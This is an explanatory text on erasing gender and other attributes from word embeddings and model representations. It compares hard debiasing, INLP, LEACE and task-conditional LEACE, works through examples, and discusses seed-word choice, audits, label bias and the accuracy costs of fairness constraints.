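1. **Find a gender direction.** Take ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". Find the single direction g, of length 1, that accounts for most of the differences within the pairs.
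2. **List the gender-definitional words.** The researchers searched 26,377 common words and phrases for those whose dictionary definition contains a word like "woman", "son" or "husband". They went through the results by hand and kept 218.
3. **Extend the list.** They trained a linear classifier on the 218 and ran it on the rest of the three million words and phrases, which brought the list to 6,449.
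4. **Neutralize.** For every word w that is not on the list, subtract the gender component, leaving w − (w·g)g, and rescale the result to length 1.
5. **Equalize.** For chosen pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", average everything except gender and place the two words at equal distances on either side of neutral.

Suppose each word's vector has three numbers, one each for gender (positive means female), family and caring. The dimensions of real word vectors have no such labels. The similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

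| | Before | After neutralizing | After equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| mother | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) |
| father | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24) |
| Similarity of nurse and mother | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of nurse and father | −0.36 | 0 | 0.24 |

Neutralizing removes the gender component from "nurse" but not from "mother". "Nurse" is still closer to "mother" than to "father", because "mother" also has more of the caring component. Equalizing removes that difference, but it can also remove real differences in meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "to grandfather a regulation", which has no counterpart with "grandmother".

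The classifier in step 3 was right more than 99% of the time, mainly because almost all words are neutral, but its F-score was only 0.627. If it missed definitional words as often as it wrongly picked neutral ones, about 37% of its picks were wrong. At that rate, about 2,300 of the 6,231 words it added would be neutral. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) found "blondes" among the mistakes and point out that such a classifier learns from vectors that already contain the stereotypes.

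To test the whole method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and had ten American crowd workers rate each one. A majority judged 29 of them (19%) to be stereotypes, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon". After debiasing, that number fell to nine (6%), and scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

All nine of the remaining stereotyped analogies contain a word from the exempt list, such as "hostess" (paired with "bartender") or "maid" (paired with "housekeeper"). This was unavoidable because, after equalization, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction g. Two neutralized words don't differ along g, so they can never form a she–he analogy. The crowd test therefore shows that the method worked as designed, but it could not detect stereotypes among the neutralized words.

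### Contested words

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their choice of words partly subjective and say that it should ideally suit the application. They had web search in mind, and when in doubt they classed words as neutral, including all words for clothing.

| Word | On the list of 218? | If it keeps its gender | If it loses its gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, such as "Mary" | No, as the researchers had dropped all capitalized words | A program can work out whom "she" refers to, but a search engine may rank John above Mary | The search engine loses that cue, and so does an auditor looking for bias |
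| "pregnant" | No | The vector reflects that pregnancy mostly concerns women | A check for discrimination against women may overlook the word |
| "widow" | Yes | It stays distinct from "widower" | The two words become harder to tell apart |
| "beard" | Yes | The word remains a clue that a text describes a man | The vector allows for bearded women, whom the researchers mention as an exception |
| "actress", "waitress" | Yes, but not "actor" or "waiter" | The women's titles stay marked as female while the men's become the neutral default | "Actress" no longer specifies a woman |
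| "chairman" | Yes | The link between men and running a board survives | The title can stand for anyone who chairs |

Small inconsistencies in the list have visible effects. The list includes "beard" but not "mustache", so the treated vectors produced the analogy "she is to mustache as he is to beard", which none of the ten workers found appropriate. "Moms" was listed and kept its gender, but the British "mums" was left out. Names are also an odd case, because "Mary" and "John" help define the gender direction.

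Kumar and colleagues replace the hand-made list with a rule. A word keeps its gender if more than half of a set of dictionaries define it with a word such as "man" or "girl". They used two dictionaries, so both had to agree. Names, "beard" and "bikini" also keep their gender. Anyone can repeat this and get the same list, but much of the decision rests with the people who wrote the definitions. For example, WordNet, one of the two dictionaries, defines a vest as a men's undergarment.

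*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) uses four groups of words instead of two: masculine, feminine, neutral and stereotypical. Masculine and feminine words keep their gender association, while neutral and stereotypical words lose it. A word like "bikini" can therefore stay associated with women even though it isn't female by definition. Someone still has to supply examples for each group.

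### Languages with grammatical gender

Spanish assigns a gender to every noun, so "agua" (water) is feminine although water has no sex. A male nurse is an "enfermero" and a female nurse is an "enfermera", so the two words differ in both grammar and meaning. Neutralizing every job title, as one might in English, would make the vectors represent Spanish less accurately.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates two directions. It computes a grammatical direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, and another direction from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). It then subtracts from the second direction its component along the first, which leaves a direction for gender in the ordinary sense.

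Nouns for objects lose their component along this remaining direction but keep their grammatical gender. Job titles with two forms keep both kinds of gender. In the untreated Spanish vectors, the feminine forms tended to lie further from neutral than the masculine ones, and Zhou and colleagues make the two forms symmetric. If "enfermera" sits at 0.5 on the female side and "enfermero" at 0.3 on the male side, moving both by 0.1 towards the male side puts each 0.4 from neutral. For 58 job titles, the treatment reduced the difference in gender association between the two sets of forms from 3.69 to 0.31, with almost no change on a word-similarity test.

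Researchers must also decide how to handle job titles that have only one form. Zhou and colleagues leave out words like the French "médecin" (doctor), while *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) puts the Spanish "fiscal" (prosecutor) on both its masculine and its feminine list.

The distinction matters because grammatical gender can affect word embeddings more than stereotypes do. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that in German and Spanish, the association of masculine nouns with male words and feminine nouns with female words was much stronger than the association of men with careers and women with family. Someone who applied the English method unchanged to these languages could remove mostly grammatical gender and mistake this for a reduction in bias.

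### Selecting words by measurement

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, labeling words by their position between "he" and "she" rather than by their meaning. They used the 7,500 words furthest toward "he," the 7,500 furthest toward "she," and 7,500 with almost no component in either direction, all from the 150,000 most common words in GloVe.

This avoids arguments about "beard" and "widow", but the labels don't separate words that are female by definition from words that are female by stereotype. "Mother" and "nurse" get the same label if both lie far enough towards "she". INLP also applies its projection to every word. Before the projection, the closest neighbours of "himself" were "him", "herself" and "his". Afterwards they were "herself", "oneself" and "he".

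First names changed more after INLP. The neighbours of "robert" had been "richard", "william" and "james", but the closest was now "pattinson", the surname of an actor. For "sophia", "anna" was replaced by "hagia", as in the Istanbul landmark. Women's names had been associated with family and the arts, and men's names with careers, mathematics and science, but none of these associations was statistically significant after INLP. An employer ranking job applicants may want exactly that, but a program that has to choose between "himself" and "herself" for Robert would have lost useful information.

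### Old associations among treated words

The crowd test could not show whether neutralized words still carry gender associations in their relations to one another. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested this on the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. It excluded the definitional words, so any gender association it found had to come from words that were supposed to be neutral.

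A clustering program divided the 500 words most associated with "he" before debiasing and the 500 most associated with "she" into two groups, without using the he/she labels. After debiasing, the groups matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the original association of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

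The edit's small size helps to explain this. For 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average gender component of 0.08 in vectors of length 1. If two words both have that component, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to the similarity between them. Removing the component hardly affects which words are neighbours.

INLP did better on some of these tests. After 35 rounds, the overlap between the clusters and the old associations fell from 100% to 0.31%. But professions that had leaned towards one gender still tended to have neighbours that had leaned the same way, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

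Some of this clustering comes from shared subject matter rather than stereotypes. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may stay close to other scientific words for this reason. "Knee surgery" and "training camp", two of the male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's test, would likewise be close in any collection of sports news. But the reason for the clustering makes little difference in a hiring model. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to favour men from such clusters, even if none of the words is closer to "he" than to "she".

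### How stable the word lists are

Every method here starts from a few words, often called seeds, that someone chose to represent gender. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and many gave no clear reason for their choices.

Different word lists for the same concept can lead to different conclusions. Antoniak and Mimno measured how close six published lists of "female" words were to unpleasant words in two sets of book reviews. The lists agreed fairly well in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography. One list consisted of words such as "nanny" and "librarians", which are associated with women by stereotype, not by definition.

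Pairing also matters, since shuffling the partners among the ten original gender pairs left no single direction that stood out. The texts can also add unwanted associations to the gender direction. In New York Times articles from the spring of 2016, the words at its male end included "his", "himself", "baseball" and "syndergaard", the name of a pitcher, so erasing this direction would remove some information about baseball.

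van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of these results. In the original study, two lists with similar meanings gave a less clear-cut direction. In the replication, this pattern held for Wikipedia and the New York Times but not for the book reviews.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) viewed ordinary gender pairs more favourably in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained each type of embedding 32 times on each of three text collections and scored words against 23 pairs from two earlier papers. Most scores were consistent across training runs and pairs, but plural pairs such as "boys" and "girls" were less reliable than singular ones, and rare words were less reliable than common ones.

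The main disagreement was among three rules for turning the vectors into a score. One counts a word's male-leaning and female-leaning neighbours, as Gonen and Goldberg did, while the other two compare the word directly with the gender pair. Whether "nurse" still counts as biased after treatment can therefore depend on the rule. Du and colleagues also stress that they tested only consistency, so the twenty-three pairs could give consistent scores and still miss part of what people mean by gender bias.

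Together, these studies suggest that conventional pairs of common words are a fairly safe way to find a gender direction in a large collection of texts. The studies give much less reason to trust lists of names or occupations, or any list borrowed for a small or specialized collection.

### The same choice in language models

In a language model, the vector for "nurse" changes with the sentence, so nobody can keep a fixed list of vectors to leave unedited. A linear eraser usually applies the same edit to every vector at a given layer, including those for "mother". People instead choose the examples that determine which direction the eraser removes. A common method takes the difference between the average vectors of two sets of prompts as that direction, much as Mean Projection does with two groups.

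*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets often also differ in length, sentence structure or answer format, and that d may capture those differences instead of the intended concept.

Stereotypes can enter the gender direction in the same way. Suppose a sentence about a woman adds g to the vector and one about a man subtracts g, while a stereotypically feminine trait adds s and a masculine one subtracts s. If every sentence fits the stereotype, the difference between the average vectors for women and men is d = 2g + 2s. If 80% of them fit, d = 2g + 1.2s, and the stereotype cancels out only at 50%. To remove the stereotype and keep factual gender, one would instead hold the person's gender fixed and vary the trait.

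Recent papers make this choice in different ways:

- *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) finds a gender direction from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits.
- *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses sentences with two labels, one for the person's gender and one for whether the sentence fits the stereotype. With both labels, a researcher can check the balance.
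- *EquiSteer* (2026), which works on image generators, combines nine pairs such as "a man" and "a woman" with 14 contexts such as "on a beach", for 126 pairs of prompts. They contain no occupations or names, and they treat gender as binary.

A mistake in the examples can show up in the output. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction computed from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man". Using it to make the person in a picture older also changed the person's gender.

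The old word lists are also still in use. Limisiewicz and colleagues removed stereotypes about 219 professions from Llama models, using professions from the 2016 annotations by Bolukbasi's team. To mark the factual gender that their method should keep, they added 13 pairs, including "king" and "queen" but also "chairman" and "chairwoman". A company that wants "chairman" to apply to anyone would have to change that list.

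Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers publish their seeds with the reasons for choosing them, and compare the results with those from other lists. The same check works for prompts and for labels of people. A developer can repeat the edit with a second set and see which answers change. If "nurse" loses its association with women under both sets but "widow" keeps its gender under only one, the developer needs to decide how to treat "widow".

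## Erasing across the whole population or within each outcome

Nurses make up 9.4% of the women in the biographies and 0.8% of the men, so the word "nurse" is a clue to gender. Global erasure makes gender linearly unpredictable over the whole population, so a linear classifier can't recover it from the vectors even through the profession. Task-conditional erasure makes gender linearly unpredictable only among people who share a task label, such as among nurses. It keeps the link between gender and nursing and removes the other linear information about gender from the vectors.

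Choosing global erasure means treating the link between the concept and the outcome as illegitimate. Choosing task-conditional erasure means accepting that link, for instance on the grounds that a profession is a qualification a decision may use. LEACE and most other erasers are global.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has records for 100 women and 100 men, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men are nurses. Each person's representation consists of two numbers. Y is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and Z is 1 for women and 0 for men.

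After global erasure, every linear score must have the same average for women and men. A score that gives *a* points for being a nurse (Y = 1) and *b* points for being a woman (Z = 1) averages 0.8a + b among the women and 0.2a among the men. These averages are equal only if b = −0.6a. The only score left, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant, is therefore Y − 0.6Z, which averages 0.2 in both groups.

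| People | Number | Score after global erasure | Score after task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Other men | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Other women | 20 | −0.6 | 0 |

Global erasure has met its own standard, but anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now tell their gender from the score. An employer who interviewed the 20 people with the highest scores would see all 20 male nurses and none of the 80 female ones.

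Task-conditional erasure leaves Y unchanged. All nurses then have the same score, and if the employer picked 20 of them at random, 16 would be women on average. Gender is still fairly easy to guess from the score. If we pick one woman and one man at random, the woman has the higher score 64% of the time and they tie 32% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.8.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this figure the imputation ceiling. It is the highest possible AUC for predicting Z from the task label alone, and it equals 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the groups' base rates (0.6 in the example). Conditional leakage is any information about Z that the vectors contain beyond what the task label provides.

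### Why a useful representation cannot meet both standards

He and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, a representation can be linearly guarded both globally and within each task label only if its linear scores no longer distinguish the task labels on average.

The proof is short. Suppose a score meets the conditional standard, so that nurses average g₁ and other people average g₀, whatever their gender. If a share π of a group are nurses, that group's average is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The averages for women and men then differ by

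β(g₁ − g₀).

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score no longer differs between nurses and everyone else.

A more powerful global eraser has the same problem, because the argument applies to whole distributions as well as averages. If a representation is statistically independent of gender but still contains information about nursing, it must also contain information about gender among people with the same label.

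When base rates are equal, the two standards no longer conflict, but they still differ. Suppose two independent, fair coin flips determined gender and profession, and the representation recorded only whether the flips matched. No one could infer anything about gender from the representation alone, but someone who also knew the profession could work it out exactly.

The conflict also affects accuracy. In the example, global erasure reduces the distance between a female nurse and a man who isn't a nurse from 1 to 0.4. This would do no harm if scores were exact, but real scores are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the unedited score ranks a nurse above a non-nurse 92% of the time. After global erasure, He and colleagues' formula gives 71% for comparisons between a female nurse and a man who isn't a nurse, which make up 64% of all comparisons between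 nurses and non-nurses. Some other comparisons become easier, but the overall figure falls to 79%.

### How TC-LEACE works

Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), has four steps:

1. Take a sample of vectors with both labels, Y and Z. Compute the overall mean μ and the whitening matrix W from everyone, as LEACE does.
2. Compute the covariance between the vectors and Z separately for each task label. Call the results c₁ (nurses) and c₀ (everyone else).
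3. Whiten both, and let Q be the projection onto the directions that Wc₁ and Wc₀ span. There are at most two.
4. Edit every vector with r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

This is the LEACE formula with a different Q. LEACE bases its Q on the overall covariance C, which is a sum of three parts:

C = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of people who are nurses, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women among nurses and among everyone else, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of those two groups. The last term comes from the link between gender and nursing. LEACE removes the direction of the whole sum, whereas TC-LEACE removes c₀ and c₁ and isn't designed to cancel the last term.

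In the agency example, TC-LEACE replaces each person's gender with the share of women among people with the same label, which is 0.8 for nurses and 0.2 for the rest. The only information left about a person's gender is what their profession implies.

TC-LEACE changes the vectors less on average than any other affine map that meets the conditional standard. It needs the labels only for fitting, so it can edit a new person's vector without knowing their profession or gender. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) had already fitted a separate LEACE projection for each task label, inside a network that compresses images and sound for transmission. Their system has to predict the label before it can choose the projection.

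### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on a privacy problem. A hospital wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, and the hospital doesn't want the vectors to reveal who has had one.

The data were 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886. The table gives AUCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The attacker is either a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation.

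| Task | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker detects a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker detects a tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attacker only, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear model detects pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network detects pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE reduced the accuracy of a linear pneumothorax detector. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss, with almost the same leakage among patients who shared a diagnosis. Neither method came close to hiding the tubes from a neural network, so a hospital worried about a determined attacker would need another safeguard, such as restricting who receives the vectors.

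LEACE hurt detection mostly where the theory predicts. Before erasure, the linear detector found treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the chest tube as a clue. After LEACE, the treated ones were harder to find.

TC-LEACE did worse than LEACE among patients without a pneumothorax, where the linear attacker's AUC was 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. Only 170 images in the collection showed a tube but no pneumothorax, and each fitting sample contained about 100 of them, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. When the researchers fitted the erasers to the same vectors they released, the AUC fell to 0.502 for TC-LEACE and 0.564 for LEACE.

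A method that other researchers had proposed for medical vectors made the problem worse. It subtracts the average difference between the groups from each patient's vector, which requires knowing who had a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The subtraction cancels the link between the tube and the diagnosis by shifting the vectors of all patients who had a tube, but this shift makes those patients easier to identify within a diagnosis.

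### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The hospital data provide only one value of β, so He and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each of 85 combinations, they treated one attribute as the task and another as sensitive, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.684. The strongest link was between smiling and high cheekbones. They tested four general-purpose image models.

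After LEACE, the attacker's average AUC among people with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. The attacker kept more than 90% of its original advantage over chance. TC-LEACE lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 more than LEACE did.

On accuracy, the case for TC-LEACE is good when the sensitive attribute and the task label are strongly linked, and weak otherwise. The researchers measured the part of a linear model's AUC loss that comes from comparing people who differ in the sensitive attribute. In the third of attribute-label pairs with the strongest links, this loss was 0.031 to 0.039 under LEACE, and TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of it. In the third with the weakest links, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after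 correction for multiple tests, so the prediction the researchers had fixed in advance failed.

### Where INLP and SPLINCE belong

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that gender can be guarded across a whole dataset while remaining predictable among nurses. They therefore changed INLP so that each round trains its classifier on examples from one randomly chosen task class. They used this version to remove race from tweets and gender from the biographies. With 300 rounds and 28 professions, each profession gets about 11 rounds.

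INLP is usually described as a global method, but the version behind its best-known fairness results is task-conditional. That version suits the fairness measure used, the TPR gap, which also compares people within a profession. On BERT's vectors, the combined gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470, so much of the correlation remained.

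SPLICE, which later work calls SPLINCE, removes the covariance with gender and preserves the covariance with the task label, but it still makes the averages for women and men equal over the whole population. By He and colleagues' theorem, it therefore leaves gender readable within at least one task label whenever base rates differ. In the agency example, it would leave the same score as LEACE, Y − 0.6Z.

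| Method | Where Z becomes linearly unpredictable | Link between Z and the task label |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, basic INLP | Whole population | Cancelled in linear scores |
| SPLINCE | Whole population | Cancelled in linear scores, with the task covariance preserved |
| INLP, one class per round | Within each class, approximately | Kept |
| TC-LEACE | Within each class of the fitting sample | Kept |

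SPLINCE can still be the better global method when later parts of the model stay fixed. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* tested it on Llama models with professions scored for stereotype and for factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 before erasure, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 15.7, 12.1 and 24.3, so SPLINCE made that model rely more on factual gender than it had before erasure. But linear pneumothorax detectors and attackers retrained on the edited vectors gave nearly identical results with SPLINCE and LEACE.

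### Audits that match the choice

A common check is to train a linear probe for Z on the erased vectors and confirm that it does no better than chance. This check is uninformative on the data used to fit LEACE, because LEACE guarantees the result. In the CelebA experiments, the probe's AUC on that data was always exactly 0.5. On data from new people, the AUC was about 0.54 to 0.55 for a linear attacker and 0.86 to 0.90 for a neural network.

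For global erasure, an auditor should train linear and nonlinear probes on the erased vectors of people outside the fitting sample, test them on a third group, and compare the results with chance. This test would be misleading for task-conditional erasure, which is meant to preserve whatever the task label implies about Z. In the X-ray table, TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE across all patients (0.857 against 0.804), although Z is almost equally predictable under both methods within a diagnosis. The auditor should instead give the probe the task label and measure how well it predicts Z among people who share that label.

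Another audit compares the attacker with a guess based on the task label alone. Eid and colleagues found that a neural network identified gender from their erased CelebA vectors with 54.8% accuracy, while guessing from the label alone was 58.0% accurate. They concluded that the vectors revealed no more than the task prediction did. He and colleagues object that although beating the label proves leakage, failing to beat it doesn't rule leakage out. In the agency example, ranking people by Y − 0.6Z gives an AUC for gender of only 0.64, well below the ceiling of 0.8, yet the same score identifies every nurse's gender.

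Conditional results should be reported separately for each outcome, along with the number of people each result is based on. The combined figure in He and colleagues' paper weights each diagnosis by the number of possible pairs of one patient with a tube and one without. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Because more than 3,000 images showed neither, comparisons involving those 34 account for just over half of the weight in the combined figure.

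### When the task label is biased

The main objection to task-conditional erasure is that it takes the task label as given. If the label is biased, so is the link that the eraser preserves. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes this point about equalized odds, the requirement that true-positive and false-positive rates match across groups. A model trained on biased police records can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce the bias. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) goes further and says that equal error rates "reproduce existing biases". *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* extends the objection to law, arguing that fairness measures should be judged by how they treat historical inequality.

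The objection is weak for the X-rays, where experts marked the collapsed lungs on the images themselves, but much stronger when the label is a manager's rating or a past hiring decision. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* ties the choice to the worldviews described earlier. Accepting the label as accurate favours equalized odds, the counterpart of task-conditional erasure, while assuming that the groups are really equal favours demographic parity, the counterpart of global erasure.

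Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove a limit to the harm in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. If the groups' representations have the same distribution within each outcome, no classifier that uses them can have a larger gap in selection rates than the gap in the labels. In the American census data they used, 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, so the gap in selection rates could not exceed about 20 points. Task-conditional erasure that fully matched the distributions could therefore preserve the disparity in the labels but not add to it.

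How the label went wrong also matters. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study two faults that can affect a disadvantaged group B: its qualified members may be labeled unqualified, or they may be missing from the records. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, 50 of them qualified, and the vector contains one number for true qualification and one for group. Applying the two kinds of linear erasure gives these results:

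| Fault in group B's records | Left by global erasure | Left by task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 qualified people labeled unqualified | Qualification | Nothing |
| 25 qualified people missing | Qualification, plus a bonus of 1/6 for members of B | Qualification |

In the first case, the groups are equally qualified, so global erasure removes only information about group membership. But among people labeled unqualified, a third of group B are actually qualified and nobody in group A is. True qualification predicts group membership among these people, so TC-LEACE removes it as leakage. This is worse than preserving a bias, because it destroys the information that could have corrected the bias. In the second case, the labels are right but the base rates in the records are wrong, and global erasure compensates for a difference that doesn't exist in the population.

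Blum and Stangl prove a related result for classifiers. When some qualified people are labeled unqualified, equalized odds rules out the best classifier, because accepting those people counts as a false positive. Requiring only equal true-positive rates recovers the best classifier under both faults, provided that group B isn't too large and the labels aren't too noisy. The corresponding eraser would remove Z only among people labeled qualified, and in the example it leaves qualification intact under both faults. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity for both faults, but a perfect classifier satisfies it in the mislabeling example because it accepts half of each group.

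These results assume that the two groups are equally qualified and that the faults affect qualified members of group B at random, but prejudice may be more selective. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) shows that if past decision-makers gave one group more benefit of the doubt, a classifier adjusted to satisfy equalized odds on their records can still violate it in the wider population and disadvantage the same group as before.

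A conditional audit can't detect any of this, since it sorts people by the same faulty label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured how misleading such checks can be by deliberately corrupting the labels for one group of CelebA images. As the corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% against the correct ones. Before choosing task-conditional erasure, an employer should therefore have a random sample relabeled by assessors who can't see applicants' names or gender, and check whether the original labels are wrong more often for one group.

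## What erasure costs in accuracy and who bears the cost

Erasing gender or race usually makes a model somewhat worse at its task. If base rates differ and decisions must satisfy demographic parity, some error is unavoidable. The rest of the loss depends on the method, the data and the labels used to measure accuracy.

### The least error that parity allows

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

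Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a model selects the same share s of each. If s is below 60%, the model must reject some qualified members of A. If s is above 60%, it must select some unqualified ones. Either way, its error rate in A is at least the distance between s and 60%. By the same reasoning, its error rate in B is at least the distance between s and 30%. Therefore

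error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − s| + |0.3 − s| ≥ 0.3,

and at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The table gives the best results any model could achieve.

| Share selected from each group | Error in A | Error in B | Who is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | Half of A's qualified members miss out |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | A quarter of A's qualified members miss out, and a third of those selected from B are unqualified |
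| 60% | 0% | 30% | Half of those selected from B are unqualified |

The two groups' error rates add up to 30 points in every row, but the split between the groups varies. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can stay small while a minority group suffers a large one. If B made up 10% of the applicants, selecting 60% of each group would give an overall error rate of 3%, and selecting 30% would give 27%. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy compatible with parity would therefore select 60%, and all the errors would fall on B. Those errors would be selections of unqualified members of B, who might welcome a job but not a loan they can't repay.

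The bound gives the minimum total error at parity, which may be more than the error that parity adds. For a classifier that identifies nurses in the biographies, the error rates for the two genders must add up to at least 8.6 percentage points. A classifier that already makes more errors than that might reach parity with little further loss of accuracy.

### When linear erasure falls under the bound

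The bound applies to yes-or-no decisions only if the groups are selected at equal rates. LEACE doesn't guarantee this, because it equalises average scores. In the earlier agency example, LEACE left male nurses with a score of 1, female nurses with 0.4, other men with 0 and other women with −0.6. An employer who selects everyone above 0.2 gets all 100 nurses and nobody else. These decisions contain no errors even though the base rates differ by 60 points, because the employer selects men and women at different rates and the bound therefore doesn't apply.

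The proof does apply to the scores themselves, since it uses only averages. If the employer treats each score as an estimate of a value that is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, the average errors for women and men add up to at least 0.6, no matter what constant the employer adds to the scores.

Linear erasure brings yes-or-no decisions under the bound when equal averages also mean equal shares above the cut-off. This happens, for example, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If nonlinear erasure succeeds in matching the groups' whole distributions, every classifier that uses the vectors is subject to the bound. For an imperfect match, Zhao and colleagues give the version

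error in A + error in B ≥ difference in base rates − d,

where d is the largest difference between the groups in the share of vectors that fall in any one region. With base rates of 60% and 30% and a d of 0.2, the minimum drops from 30 points to 10. It disappears if the distributions match only within each outcome, as in task-conditional erasure.

### The cost as the correlation grows

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how the accuracy lost to INLP depends on how strongly race and sentiment are correlated. They used Blodgett's tweets, with race inferred from dialect and sentiment (happy or sad) inferred from emoji. They kept the numbers of happy and sad tweets equal, as well as the numbers in African-American and standard English, and varied only how sentiment was split between the dialects. At a skew of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American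 English.

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 4 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 15 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 17 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

If the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, as the original classifier's rising accuracy suggests, Zhao and Gordon's bound shows how much of these losses parity could explain. At a skew of 0.8, the base rates for "happy" are 80% and 20%, so no classifier that satisfied parity could be more than 70% accurate. At 0.7, the limit is 80%, only a point below the original accuracy. Parity alone would therefore explain most of the loss at 0.8 but hardly any at 0.7. Much of the loss at 0.7 probably comes from INLP itself, especially since it removed race within each sentiment class and so wasn't meant to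 produce parity here.

Akbari and colleagues repeated the test with their nonlinear eraser and also found that a greater skew made the trade-off worse. They attribute this to sampling, because a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related. If that is the cause, fitting the eraser to a more representative sample should improve the trade-off, but it would not help a developer whose future users have the same skew.

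### Results on the biographies

The biographies have a fixed correlation between gender and profession, so here the comparison is between methods and types of vector.

| Vectors and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
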